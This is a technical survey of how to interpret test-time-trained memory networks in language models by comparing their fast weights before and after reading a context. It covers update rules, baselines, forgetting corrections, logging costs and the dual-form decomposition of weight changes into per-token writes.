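# Interpreting test-time-trained memory networks by comparing their weights before and after use

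## Memory networks that learn from their context, and what a weight difference is

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention layers store two vectors for every token and scan all of them whenever a new token arrives, so the store grows with the text. Recurrent networks instead compress earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, which uses less memory and computation but loses detail. Test-time training (TTT) is an attempt at a better fixed-size state. The state is itself a small neural network, and the model changes that network's weights by gradient descent as it reads. "Test time" means ordinary use, after the main training has ended.

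After a test-time-trained memory network processes a long document, some of its weights have changed. The difference between the new and old weights should contain, in some form, what the network stored from the document. Whether anyone can interpret that difference is a harder question and depends on how the weights changed.

The weights that change during reading are called *fast weights*. The rest, which are fixed after ordinary training, are called *slow weights*. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) use the same terms in *Test-Time Training Done Right*. The fast weights make up a small network called the *memory network*.

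### One write and one read

Most later work starts from a recipe that Sun, Li and colleagues set out in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024). A TTT layer receives a vector $x_t$ for each token and multiplies it by three slow-weight matrices, which gives a key $k_t = \theta_K x_t$, a value $v_t = \theta_V x_t$ and a query $q_t = \theta_Q x_t$. The key works as a label, the value is what the layer files under that label, and the query is the label it searches with later. The memory network, written $f_W$ because $W$ holds its weights, should return the value when it receives the key. A squared error measures how far off it is:

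$$\ell(W; x_t) = \lVert f_W(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The layer then takes one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$,

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta \, \nabla_W \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

and computes its output by passing the query through the changed network, $z_t = f_{W_t}(q_t)$. The update is a *write*; the pass with the query is a *read*.

The simplest memory is a single matrix, so that $f_W(k) = Wk$. The gradient of its loss is $2(Wk - v)k^\top$, the outer product of a column vector and a row vector. If $W$ starts at $0$, $\eta = 1/2$, and keys have length one, the first write leaves $W = v_1 k_1^\top$. A read then returns $v_1$ scaled by the overlap between $k_1$ and the query, which is one if they match and zero if they are at right angles. Suppose the key of a second pair overlaps the first by an amount $c$. The memory already returns $c\,v_1$ for that key, so the second write adds only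 $(v_2 - c\,v_1)k_2^\top$, and a read with $k_1$ then returns $(1 - c^2)v_1 + c\,v_2$. What a write stores therefore depends on what the memory already held, and pairs with similar keys interfere with each other.

The last layer of a deeper memory behaves in much the same way. The gradient step adds to its weights the outer product of the hidden vector entering the layer (the *effective key*) and the error signal passed back to it (the *effective value*, which includes the step size and sign). These are not the $k$ and $v$ that the slow weights computed. In Sun and colleagues' TTT-MLP, the memory is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with two matrices and a nonlinearity between them. A normalisation step follows the MLP, so the error passes back through the normalisation before it reaches either matrix.

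Taking one step per token uses modern hardware inefficiently, so the layer combines the writes of a block of consecutive tokens, a *chunk*, into one update. Sun and colleagues used chunks of 16 tokens. The layer computes all the gradients in a chunk at the weights from the end of the previous chunk. Chunk size affects quality as well as speed. In a model of 125 million parameters, going from one batch over the whole 2,048-token sequence to chunks of 16 lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 1.70. This was the largest gain from any change they tested on the way to their final design.

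Training happens in two nested loops. The *inner loop* is the series of writes on one input, and it changes only $W$. The *outer loop* is ordinary training on a large corpus. It differentiates through the inner loop's gradient steps to adjust the three projections, the rest of the model and the step size, which Sun and colleagues make a function of the token. It also learns the *initial state* $W_0$, the values from which $W$ starts. The model resets $W$ to this same $W_0$ before each new sequence. *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a later memory design, argues for the phrase "test time memorization" on the grounds that what the memory learns typically does not carry over once it is cleared.

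### Separate memories that bind keys to values

The 2024 layers, TTT-Linear (which uses a single matrix) and TTT-MLP, belong to a family in which the memory is a separate module trained to map keys to values. Sun and colleagues tested them at up to 1.3 billion parameters. Their perplexity kept falling as the context grew towards 32,000 tokens, while that of Mamba, a popular recurrent design, levelled off after 16,000. A linear memory with one particular update schedule is equivalent to linear attention, which affects what such a memory can be said to store.

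Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the turn of 2024 to 2025, is the other origin. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, keep the squared error between $\mathcal{M}(k_t)$ and $v_t$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the memory network, and change how the gradient enters the weights:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = (1 - \alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t)$$

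The letters change meaning here. The step size is now $\theta_t$, while $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous update carries over into the present one (momentum), and $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the memory decays (forgetting). The model computes all three from the current token. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", reasoning that an input the memory predicts badly produces a large one. With momentum, a surprising token keeps affecting the memory's updates as the model reads later tokens. If $\eta$ is held at 0.9 and there is no forgetting, a single gradient eventually contributes ten times its initial amount, most of it while the model is reading other tokens. Forgetting shrinks both old writes and the initial state, which complicates the choice of a baseline.

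Behrouz and colleagues attach the memory in three ways. As a *layer*, it processes the sequence before attention does. As a *gate*, it runs beside an attention layer with a limited window, and the model mixes the two outputs. As a *context*, the model first queries the memory, attention processes the result together with the current segment, and the model writes attention's output into the memory. Each write in this third arrangement mixes many tokens with whatever the memory returned, so it can't be clearly attributed to a single token.

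Work since then has changed nearly every part of these recipes. Zhang and colleagues observed that updates every 16 or 64 tokens often used less than 5% of a graphics processor's capacity, and went the other way with LaCT (Large Chunk Test-Time Training), whose chunks run from 2,048 tokens to a million. Their language models use chunks of 2,000 or 4,000. The memory is a gated MLP with three matrices, the loss is a plain dot product, $-f_W(k_i)^\top v_i$, and the update is

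$$W \leftarrow \text{normalise}\Big(W - \nabla_W \sum_{i} \eta_i \,\mathcal{L}(f_W(k_i), v_i)\Big)$$

where normalising rescales the weights to a fixed length. An optional step called Muon first flattens the gradient so that all its directions have roughly equal strength. Both operations help stability, and both mean that the final weights are no longer a plain sum of per-token terms. The memory can also be large, up to 40% of the model's parameters, against 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs. *ATLAS* altered the objective, so that each write fits a window of recent context instead of the current token alone.

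*Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) adds Titans-style memories to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and freezes the model's original weights. It restricts attention in the first four layers to segments of the text and gives those layers three-layer memory networks to supply information from text that attention can no longer reach. On tests that hide one item in 16,000 tokens of text, segmented attention scored 0% without the memory and 88% with it, while the original model scored 100%. The remaining layers keep full attention, so old text can also reach the output without passing through the memory.

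In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) put a Titans memory into a model that chooses actions and tested it on a toy task, repeating a list of ten instructions after a delay. The model did this perfectly when each instruction came with a matching identifier at both reading and recall. When the only cue was a single "start now" bit, it scored between −5.8 and −5.6, where 0 is perfect and guessing gives about −9. They attribute the lower score to the fact that a query has to resemble the old key to retrieve anything. The weights could therefore hold content that a read fails to retrieve because the query is wrong.

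### Updating the transformer's own MLPs

A second family uses some of the transformer's own MLP weights as the fast weights. Every transformer block already contains an MLP, so the recipe doesn't require a new module.

TTT-E2E ("end to end"), from Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, also drops keys and values. Its inner loop uses the loss of ordinary language-model training, the cross-entropy of the next token, measured at the very end of the network:

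$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{chunk } i} \nabla\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_{t-1}; W_{i-1}),\, x_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the whole model and $b$ is the chunk size, 1,000 tokens in the main experiments. Only MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks change, and each of those blocks has a second, static MLP that preserves what the model learned in training. Attention covers the previous 8,000 tokens. With 3 billion parameters, the model's loss scaled with context length as well as a full-attention transformer's did, up to 128,000 tokens. But when asked for a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time, the same architecture without test-time training 7%, and full attention 99%. The updates improve prediction, but they don't store the passkey in a form the model can use.

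Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, return to keys and values but find them inside the MLP. The fast weight is the block's last matrix, the down-projection. The key is the activation vector $z_t$ that enters that matrix, and the target $\hat v_t$ is a learned mixture of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including upcoming ones. With a dot-product loss the update for chunk $i$ reduces to

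$$W^{(i+1)} = W^{(i)} + \eta \sum_{t \in \text{chunk } i} \hat v_t\, z_t^\top$$

The added term does not contain the current weights, so the total change in one layer is exactly a sum of outer products, one per token. No other method described here has a weight difference this transparent. The model applies the old weights to each chunk before updating them, and at document boundaries it restores the pre-trained matrix, which serves as the initial state. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in this form on about 35 billion further tokens. On RULER, a suite of long-context retrieval tests, it scored 77.0 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 74.8 for a model given the same further training without fast weights. *Select-TTT* (2026) builds on the same update and makes it selective by conditioning it on the query.

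The target in TTT-NTP, by Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, is the layer's own hidden state at the next position, passed through a learned projection. Their training uses the same kind of summed outer products. At inference they do something else: they collect the keys of the prompt in a matrix $X$ and the targets in $Y$, and solve one regression,

$$\Delta W = (Y - W X)\,X^\top (X X^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

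where $\lambda$ penalises large changes. They scale the result, add it to the down-projection, let the model answer, and restore the original matrix. No sequence of writes exists in this case, and the inverse matrix makes each token's share depend on all the others. Ouyang and colleagues report gains of 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER over four released models. They also found that In-Place TTT, under matched data and compute, did not improve on the released models at all. That need not contradict Feng and colleagues, whose comparison was with a further-trained twin, but it does leave the size of the benefit open.

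### Which of these models one can get hold of

| System | Fast weights | Source | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Linear, TTT-MLP | separate matrix or two-layer MLP | Sun and colleagues | yes, in JAX and PyTorch |
| LaCT | separate gated MLP | Zhang and colleagues | yes |
| Titans | separate MLP | Behrouz and colleagues | third-party versions |
| Titan-Llama | separate three-layer MLPs | Pan and Behrouz | yes |
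| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of blocks | Tandon and colleagues | yes |
| In-Place TTT | down-projections | Feng and colleagues | yes |
| TTT-NTP | down-projections | Ouyang and colleagues | yes |

Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, found no official code for Titans and several gaps in its description, such as whether predictions come from the last chunk or from all of them, and wrote their own version. Waide and Lieck built on another reimplementation, by Wang. A weight difference measured on a reimplementation is mainly evidence about that reimplementation and may not hold for the original model.

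The papers' announcements mention code, but a study of weight differences also needs the weights trained in the outer loop. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B are free to download, but without the learned target projections of TTT-NTP or In-Place TTT, their test-time weight updates would not be meaningful. Anyone starting out should check each repository for checkpoints and otherwise plan to train the model. Titan-Llama looks like the Titans-style option that needs the least compute to train, since its trainable parts make up about 1% of a one-billion-parameter model.

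### The weight difference, and tools from another setting

A *weight difference* is a memory's fast weights after it processes a context, minus a stated baseline. The baseline is usually the initial state, which gives $\Delta W = W_T - W_0$. A memory with three matrices has three weight differences, and a model with memories in many layers and heads has a set for each memory.

*Model diffing* is the study of what changed inside a model between two versions. Researchers already use it, mostly to compare models before and after fine-tuning, which is further ordinary training on narrower data. They may compare the weights or the activations, which are the vectors the two versions compute on the same text.

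Much of this work relies on sparse dictionaries. A sparse dictionary is a long, learned list of directions, called features, from which any one activation vector can be approximately rebuilt by adding a few together. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name, which raw coordinates seldom do. A *crosscoder* is a sparse dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, with one direction per model for each feature. If a feature's direction is strong in one model and almost absent in the other, fine-tuning may have added or removed that feature. A *difference autoencoder* instead learns its dictionary on one model's activations minus the other's.

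A *task vector* is a weight difference treated as a vector that can be scaled, or added to or subtracted from a model's weights. Adding it to the original model produces the fine-tuned behaviour, and subtracting it may weaken that behaviour. When two task vectors are added together, their effects sometimes combine.

Researchers developed all of these tools on fine-tuned models. No published study appears to have applied a crosscoder or a task vector to the memory of a TTT layer or a Titans module, and three features of these memories make it unsafe to assume that the tools transfer.

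Fine-tuning produces one new model, and a team can spend months comparing it with the original. A memory network produces what is in effect a new model for every context, and another after each chunk, so a dictionary that took great effort to train on one document's memory may be of no use for the next. But an experimenter can produce thousands of before-and-after pairs in an afternoon and control exactly how the texts differ.

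The change also comes from thousands of tokens rather than millions of training examples seen in shuffled order, so one odd sentence can leave a visible mark. With so few tokens, it is practical to keep a *write log*, a record made during inference of the vectors that produced each write and the tokens they came from. Nobody has an equivalent record for a typical fine-tune.

Most importantly, the outer loop trained the slow weights to use the change. Tandon and colleagues show how much this matters in a toy transformer without attention. Test-time updates from an ordinarily trained starting point barely beat having no memory, while the same updates from a starting point trained for them came close to full attention. In a related test on their small Titans, Di Nepi and colleagues froze the rest of the model and updated just the memory for 50 epochs, and accuracy changed only in the fourth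 decimal place. They suspect a mismatch between the frozen projections and the evolving memory. Titan-Llama worked with a frozen backbone, but its outer loop had trained the added parts that write to and read from the memory. A memory's $\Delta W$ therefore seems to have meaning only relative to the slow weights around it. Those weights supply the keys it responds to, and later layers process its output.

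### Four things "readable" can mean

Suppose a model has read a long lease that sets the rent at 900 euros, and someone claims to have found the rent in the weight difference. That claim could mean any of four things, and evidence for one doesn't support the others.

It may mean that part of the change is *traceable* to specific tokens. For In-Place TTT, a complete write log is enough to establish this, because the logged outer products add up to $\Delta W$ apart from rounding. Tracing a component identifies its source but not its effect. For example, every update in TTT-E2E traces back to a known chunk of text, including the chunk that contains the passkey, but the model still cannot produce the passkey.

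A stronger claim is that someone can *state its meaning* in words specific enough to be wrong, such as "the rent is 900 euros". "Something about money" is too vague because it would fit many of the lease's clauses.

A component's stated meaning should also *predict* its effect on outputs. Since anyone can run the changed network and see what it does, a prediction counts only if it is made from the stated meaning before the run and covers questions that were not used to find that meaning. For example, if the component holds the rent, it should change the answer to "what does the tenant pay per year?" but not the answer about the notice period.

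The last is *removal* with the expected result, meaning that when the component is taken out, the model can no longer recall the rent but keeps the rest. The update rules complicate this. In a TTT-MLP or Titans memory, each later write corrected errors that earlier writes had helped to shape, so subtracting the rent's own write does not give the weights the model would have had without that clause. Even in In-Place TTT, the subtraction is exact only within a layer, because changing one layer changes the activations, and hence the keys, in the layers above it. Attention may also hold its own copy of the number. The fair comparison is a second run on the same lease without the rent clause.

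## Recording the memory before and after it reads

The meaning of a weight difference depends on its baseline and, in many designs, on how much the update rule shrank the old weights while the memory was reading.

### Timing the snapshots

If a model writes in chunks, its fast weights change only at chunk boundaries, so one snapshot per boundary captures every state that a token can read. The language models of Zhang and colleagues read before they write. Tokens in a chunk query the weights left by the previous chunk, because the update for their own chunk uses text that comes after them. The snapshot for a chunk should therefore be taken after that chunk's update and before the weights are reset to their initial state for the next document.

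The last chunk of a document may never be written to the memory. In *Universal Test-Time Training*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) train language models on sequences of eight chunks and skip the write after the eighth, since no later token would read it. If the rent clause of the lease were in that last chunk, it would never enter the fast weights, and a correct answer about the rent would have to come from attention. Adding a chunk of neutral text after the lease solves this.

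Momentum also delays the writes. At a momentum of 0.9 without forgetting, a gradient takes about ten steps to make 65% of its eventual contribution. A snapshot taken right after the rent clause would miss most of that contribution, which would still be in the momentum buffer (the running total of past gradients that feeds later updates).

### Three baselines

Subtracting the *initial state* shows how the whole context has changed the weights. The experimenter needs to save the initial state only once, and the differences from many documents share a starting point. The drawback is that each difference includes the effects of everything in the context. One rent clause accounts for only a small part of the change a long lease makes, and some of that change probably comes from features that all English text shares. The experimenter can estimate this shared part by averaging the differences from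 many unrelated documents, and then subtract it.

Subtracting the state after the *previous chunk* gives a narrower measure of what this chunk changed, given everything before it. This is the natural choice for finding where in a document a change arose. Momentum makes the measure less exact, since part of the change comes from earlier chunks. In some of Cai and colleagues' models, each token writes to one of several small networks, called experts, and an expert that receives no new write can still change because of its earlier momentum.

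The size of the weight difference for a chunk can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that Muon, which evens out the strengths of a gradient's directions, also removes the gradient's absolute scale, so the step sizes reflect only how much tokens matter relative to others in the same chunk. A chunk of boilerplate may then change the weights about as much as a chunk full of new facts.

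Some designs don't carry the memory over from one stretch of text to the next. *Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a sequence into segments and keeps each segment's final memory for later reads. In one version, each segment's memory starts from the previous segment's final state, so that state is a sensible baseline. In the other, each segment starts from an independent state, and the right baseline is that starting state, because subtracting the previous segment's memory would mix two unrelated pieces of text.

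The third option is a *matched context* that differs in one fact. The experimenter runs the lease once with a rent of 900 euros and once with 700, and subtracts the second memory from the first. This answers the question "what does this fact change?", and it cancels most of what the two runs have in common. (Matched contexts can also test a finished interpretation, which is a separate use.) In a linear memory with the same key $k$ in both runs, one write each from zero would leave

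$$\Delta W = (v_{900} - v_{700})\,k^\top$$

The difference preserves the key but contains only the contrast between the two values, so neither value can be recovered from it alone. A third run, with a neutral phrase in place of the amount, provides a reference to compare each value against.

The versions should have the same number of tokens. Otherwise every token after the clause shifts position, some cross a chunk boundary, and later writes differ for reasons unrelated to rent. Even with equal lengths, later writes don't cancel exactly, because later tokens attend to the changed number, which alters their keys and values. A memory trained on squared error also makes different corrections from then on. Muon could make this worse by amplifying small differences in weak directions of the gradient.

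### Correcting for forgetting

For a Titans memory, the plain difference from the initial state has a more basic flaw. Take the update from Behrouz and colleagues, $\mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$, and hold the forgetting rate $\alpha$ at 0.01. After 100 steps the share of the initial memory that remains is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Now suppose that every $S_t$ was zero, so that the model wrote nothing. The final memory is $0.37\,\mathcal{M}_0$, and the plain difference $\mathcal{M}_{100} - \mathcal{M}_0$ is $-0.63\,\mathcal{M}_0$, which is a scaled negative copy of the initial state and contains no newly stored content.

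The problem remains when there are real writes. Suppose the surviving writes from each of two documents add up to a vector a fifth as long as $\mathcal{M}_0$, and these two vectors are at right angles to $\mathcal{M}_0$ and to each other. The plain differences of the two documents then have a cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they look nearly identical even though the writes have no direction in common. This is a calculation rather than a measurement on a trained model, but it shows how a clustering of weight differences could easily go wrong.

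The correction is to subtract the part of the initial state that is still there. Unrolling the update gives

$$\mathcal{M}_T = \rho_T\,\mathcal{M}_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}(1-\alpha_j)\Big) S_t, \qquad \rho_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\alpha_t)$$

and the corrected difference is $\mathcal{M}_T - \rho_T\,\mathcal{M}_0$, which leaves only the writes, each weighted by how much of it survived. In the example $\rho_{100}$ is 0.37. After 1,000 steps it would be about 0.00004, and the corrected difference would be practically the same as the final weights. The previous-chunk baseline needs the same treatment. Sixteen steps at $\alpha = 0.01$ remove 15% of whatever the memory held, and without the correction that loss looks like an active erasure of old content.

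In a real model $\alpha_t$ depends on the input, so the experimenter has to log it. If one step in the hundred had $\alpha = 0.5$, perhaps because the topic changed, only 18% of the initial state would remain. Assuming that 37% remained would then leave an error of $-0.18\,\mathcal{M}_0$ in the "corrected" result. The *Memory Caching* paper writes the Titans update with $\alpha_t$ as the fraction the memory keeps instead of the fraction it loses. Its printed signs, taken literally, would also make the update increase the memory's loss instead of reducing it. The code is a more reliable source for both the meaning of $\alpha_t$ and the signs.

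The correction may not remove every trace of $\mathcal{M}_0$, because each $S_t$ comes from a gradient at the current memory, which still contains some of it. When forgetting damages a mapping that is still needed, the error rises and later writes may restore part of that mapping, so rewritten pieces of the initial state can appear among the writes. Also, if the memory has more than one layer, the corrected difference describes the weights but can't sensibly be used as a network to answer queries.

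The initial state can also shrink in memories without a forgetting gate. Zhang and colleagues use no explicit weight decay, but they rescale every row of the weight matrices to a fixed length after each update. If an update is half as long as a row and at right angles to it, 89% of the old row remains after rescaling. Cai and colleagues' routed language models add each update to the already rescaled row, so seven such updates leave 46% of the initial row. Their layer-private dense models instead keep an unscaled running total, the *master accumulator*, and rescale only the copy that tokens read, which leaves 60%.

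The correction therefore has to use the right factor for each row. Where an unscaled accumulator exists, it is easier to subtract its initial value from its final value, which gives the sum of the updates. In-Place TTT needs no correction because it neither decays nor rescales its weights.

### What else to save

Two weight snapshots are enough to compute a difference, but explaining it usually requires more information. Depending on the design, the following also need to be saved.

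| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Fast weights of every layer, head and matrix | computing the differences |
| Master accumulators | recovering the sum of updates before rescaling |
| Momentum buffers | finding content that has not fully entered the weights |
| Forgetting rates and momentum coefficients | working out how much of each earlier write remains |
| Step sizes | knowing how strongly each token wrote |
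| Normalisation factors, by row | correcting the baseline |
| Choice of expert and its weighting | knowing where each token wrote and read |
| Attention caches | resuming the run exactly |
| Token identities and chunk boundaries | linking a write to the text |

Recording every layer and head matters because nobody knows beforehand where a model will write a particular fact. Cai and colleagues' models also predict three step sizes for each token in every head, one for each of the memory's three matrices, although the step size is usually written as a single symbol, $\eta$.

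How much of the table an experimenter needs depends on the experiment. Putting new queries to a finished memory requires only the fast weights and the unchanged slow weights. To continue the document from a snapshot, the experimenter needs what Cai and colleagues call the complete recurrent state, which comprises the fast weights, accumulators, optimiser buffers and attention caches. Restoring the weights but not the momentum would produce a different memory at the next boundary.

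For Titans, even the number of memories depends on the implementation. Di Nepi and colleagues found it unclear whether the memory-as-context version is a single shallow block or a layer meant to be stacked many times. A study should state which code it used and list the tensors it saved.

Snapshots should be saved in 32-bit precision if the model keeps its fast weights that way. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps about two to three significant decimal digits, so rounding can erase a change much smaller than half a percent of a weight.

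### What the difference leaves out

The fast weights are only one place where a model can hold what it has read. Cai and colleagues' language models also have a sliding attention window over the last 4,096 tokens. In a model with 760 million parameters, the keys and values for a full window come to about 302 million numbers, seven times as many as the fast weights contain, and none of them appear in a weight difference. Attention can also carry information from further back than the window, because each layer can pass on what the layer below picked up from its own window.

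A version of the same model with the window but no memory scored 8.6% at 32,000 tokens on RULER, a suite of retrieval tests. The version with a shared memory scored 10.2%, and full attention scored 23.6%. So at that length the memory added less than two points, and most of the correct answers might have been possible without it. At 4,000 tokens the model scored 45.2% without the memory and 54.2% with it, a wider gap, although the window covers nearly the whole text there. Experimenters who want to interpret stored facts should first check, on the questions they plan to study, that the model fails when its writes are switched off.

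The final snapshot can also lack content that earlier ones had. On a test that hides a number in 16,000 tokens of text, Titans scored 75.4%. It scored 88.2% with one of the *Memory Caching* methods, which lets each token read the memories saved from earlier segments as well as the current memory. The caching model was trained to use its saved states, so the gain isn't a direct measure of what plain Titans forgets. Still, the gain is a good reason to keep snapshots taken during reading. In a caching model, the change in the current memory's weights also leaves out every older memory that the model can still read.

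### What the records cost to store

Cai and colleagues' 760-million-parameter configuration has 24 layers and a width $d$ of 1,536. Its fast weights amount to $0.75d^2$ per layer, so one snapshot contains

$$24 \times 0.75 \times 1{,}536^2 \approx 42.5 \text{ million numbers}$$

A document of 32,768 tokens fills eight chunks of 4,096 and produces seven writes. A write log needs a key and a value for each of the 28,672 tokens in the first seven chunks, in every layer. A token's key and value together have $2 \times 1{,}536 = 3{,}072$ entries across the heads of one layer.

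| Record for one document | Numbers | Bytes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snapshot of the fast weights | 42.5 million | 4 | 170 MB |
| Snapshots after all seven writes | 297 million | 4 | 1.2 GB |
| The same, with momentum buffers | 595 million | 4 | 2.4 GB |
| Keys and values of every write | 2.1 billion | 2 | 4.2 GB |
| Step sizes | 8.3 million | 4 | 33 MB |
| A separate gradient for every token | 1.2 trillion | 4 | 4.9 TB |

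Storing every token's full gradient would take too much space, even for one document, and is unnecessary. A gradient is made of outer products whose vectors can be recomputed from the logged keys and values and the weights at the start of the chunk. Storing the effective keys and effective values for all three matrices directly would take five vectors per head instead of two, or about 10.6 GB.

The write log is larger than all the snapshots together, and about as large as the store of keys and values that full attention would have kept for the same tokens. These memories are meant to avoid that much storage. For a thousand documents, final snapshots take 170 GB and write logs take 4.2 TB. A sensible compromise is to save the final weights for every document, log a small selection in full, and rerun the others when something in their weight differences needs explaining.

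### When every layer shares one memory

So far each layer has had its own memory, so a weight difference at least belongs to a known layer. Universal Test-Time Training removes that certainty. Its layers keep their own slow weights but all read from and write to one shared memory, either a single network or a pool of experts. Every layer computes its gradient $G_{c,\ell}$ for chunk $c$ at the same starting weights, and the model adds the gradients together before making one update:

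$$W^{(c)} = \mathrm{Update}\Big(W^{(c-1)},\ \sum_{\ell} G_{c,\ell}\Big)$$

Two snapshots show the effect of the sum but are not enough to recover its individual terms. The design also lets a shallow layer read what a deep layer wrote in an earlier chunk, which is impossible when each layer has its own memory.

To check whether trained models make use of this, Cai and colleagues took a 12-layer language model with 124 million parameters and measured whether the output of layer 1's read in the eighth chunk responds to small changes in earlier writes by deeper layers. The 11 deeper layers and seven earlier chunks give 77 layer-chunk pairs to test. In the shared model, all 77 had a nonzero gradient in each of 300 books, while in a model with private memories none did, which follows from its architecture. The nonzero gradients confirm that deeper layers' writes can affect layer 1's later reads,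 but a nonzero gradient can be tiny, and part of it may flow through the momentum setting that all layers share instead of through stored content.

Their interventions give more evidence about how the memory is used. They trained a second model with the same forward computation but prevented its outer loop from adjusting one layer's writes to suit another layer's reads. They then switched off all writes during use in both models, on 1,024 books. Prediction loss, measured in nats, rose by 0.00798 in the normal model and 0.00113 in the second, so the normal model depended about seven times as much on what it had written. Both effects are small beside a total loss of around three nats, as one might expect for books, where the next word can mostly be predicted from nearby text.

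The clearest result comes from an image task in which the model receives several views of an object and has to render it from a new viewpoint. Attention stays within a single view, so information from the other views has to pass through the fast weights. Cai and colleagues took an eight-layer model with 64 shared experts and blocked each of the 64 routes from a writing layer to a reading layer in turn, over 1,019 objects. Image quality fell by 0.69 decibels when layer 3 could not read what layer 8 had written, but never by more than 0.06 decibels when a layer could not read its own writes.

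For comparison, sharing the memory had gained 0.92 decibels over private memories by the last view. Removing one route at a time can understate how much a layer's own writes matter if other layers wrote much the same thing. Even so, attributing a change in this memory to the layer that reads it would usually be wrong.

The experimenter can solve part of the problem by saving each layer's gradient before the model adds them up, or by computing it later from a write log that records the layer. The image models use neither momentum nor Muon, so the change in the master accumulator is exactly the sum of the layers' contributions, and each layer's share is well defined. In the language models, the summed gradient passes through momentum, Muon and rescaling before it reaches the weights. A log can still record each layer's gradient, but there is no unique way to divide the final change among the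 layers.

The choice of expert helps somewhat in identifying the layer using it, but less in identifying the content. In the 760-million-parameter models, each layer draws mainly on eight to eleven of the 96 experts, so only two or three layers use an average expert heavily. In the image model, two tokens showing the same point on an object from different views, compared at different layers, went to the same expert 2.63% of the time, versus 1.88% for tokens showing different points and 1.56% by chance. This preference is consistent across objects but far too weak to identify what an expert has stored.

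## Splitting the change into the writes that made it

A weight difference is the sum of everything the memory wrote while reading. An experimenter who logged the writes can split this sum into one term per token, and the split is exact for the simpler update rules. The split also shows how much each earlier token contributed to a particular read. Without the log, the individual writes can't be recovered, because infinitely many sequences of writes could produce the same difference.

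### A layer as a list of its training examples

Take any layer that computes $y = Wx$ and learns by gradient descent. When it receives an input $h_t$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is the outer product of the gradient at the layer's output and the input itself. A step of size $\eta_t$ therefore adds $e_t h_t^\top$ to the weights, where $e_t = -\eta_t\, \partial \mathcal{L}/\partial y_t$ is the error signal. In a memory, $h_t$ is the effective key and $e_t$ the effective value. After $T$ steps,

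$$W_T = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t h_t^\top$$

If a query $x$ now enters the layer, each $h_t^\top x$ is a single number, so

$$W_T x = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (h_t^\top x)\, e_t$$

The left side is the usual computation with a fixed-size matrix (the *primal form*). The right side (the *dual form*) keeps every input and error signal from training, compares the query with each input, and adds up the error signals, each weighted by its input's match with the query. Both give the same output for every query, whatever the loss or the surrounding network.

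The dual form is a kind of attention, but without the transformer's softmax. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) explains that the softmax makes a transformer's match scores positive and makes them sum to one. In the dual form, the scores are raw dot products, so a past write can count negatively. A query at right angles to every stored key returns only $W_0 x$, the layer's output before any writes.

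The mathematics dates from work on the perceptron in 1964. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) applied it to deep networks and examined which training examples the layers drew on. They trained a classifier with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and saved all 384,000 inputs to each layer. For each test image, they computed its match with every saved input and added up the matches by digit.

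When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total was the right one in 75% of cases at the first layer and 85% at the last. When the network was wrong, the digit with the largest total at the last layer was the network's mistaken answer 60% of the time and the true digit 21% of the time. The matches therefore follow the network's answer, even when it is wrong. Single matches are less reliable. For one image of a six, some zeros matched at least as well as the best sixes, so relying on the write that best matches a query could mislead.

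These totals leave out the error signals. Irie and colleagues also tried weighting each match by the length of $e_t$ and found no consistent pattern, presumably because length ignores signs. Leaving out the error signals would matter for a memory, because a token whose key matches the query perfectly contributes nothing if the memory already predicted its value, making its error signal zero. The analysis should therefore use the whole term $(h_t^\top x)\,e_t$.

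In another experiment, they trained a network on digits and then on images of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The network forgot the digits even though all the digit writes were still in the sum, because the later writes outweighed them. For one image of a "1" that the network classified as a "3", the largest total at the last layer came from dresses, which carry the label 3 in the clothing set. In a memory with no decay, dropping every write after a certain point restores the earlier weights exactly, just as loading an earlier snapshot would.

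They also tested a small recurrent language model. A word from a sentence about a warship's role matched training sentences about other warships, but a similarly built sentence about the singer Nina Simone did not score highly. The paper gives a handful of such examples and doesn't report how often the matches make sense, so this is weaker evidence than the digit experiments.

Irie and colleagues name two obstacles to using the method on large models. The method needs the inputs from training, which nobody has for a finished model, and they estimate that storing those inputs would take 14 petabytes for one layer of GPT-3. Both obstacles are much smaller for a memory network, because its "training set" is one document. To save space, they suggest running the training once, computing the queries of interest, then repeating the run and keeping only the strongest matches and the totals. For a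 memory network, this would replace gigabytes of log with a short table for each query.

### Deeper memories, momentum and decay

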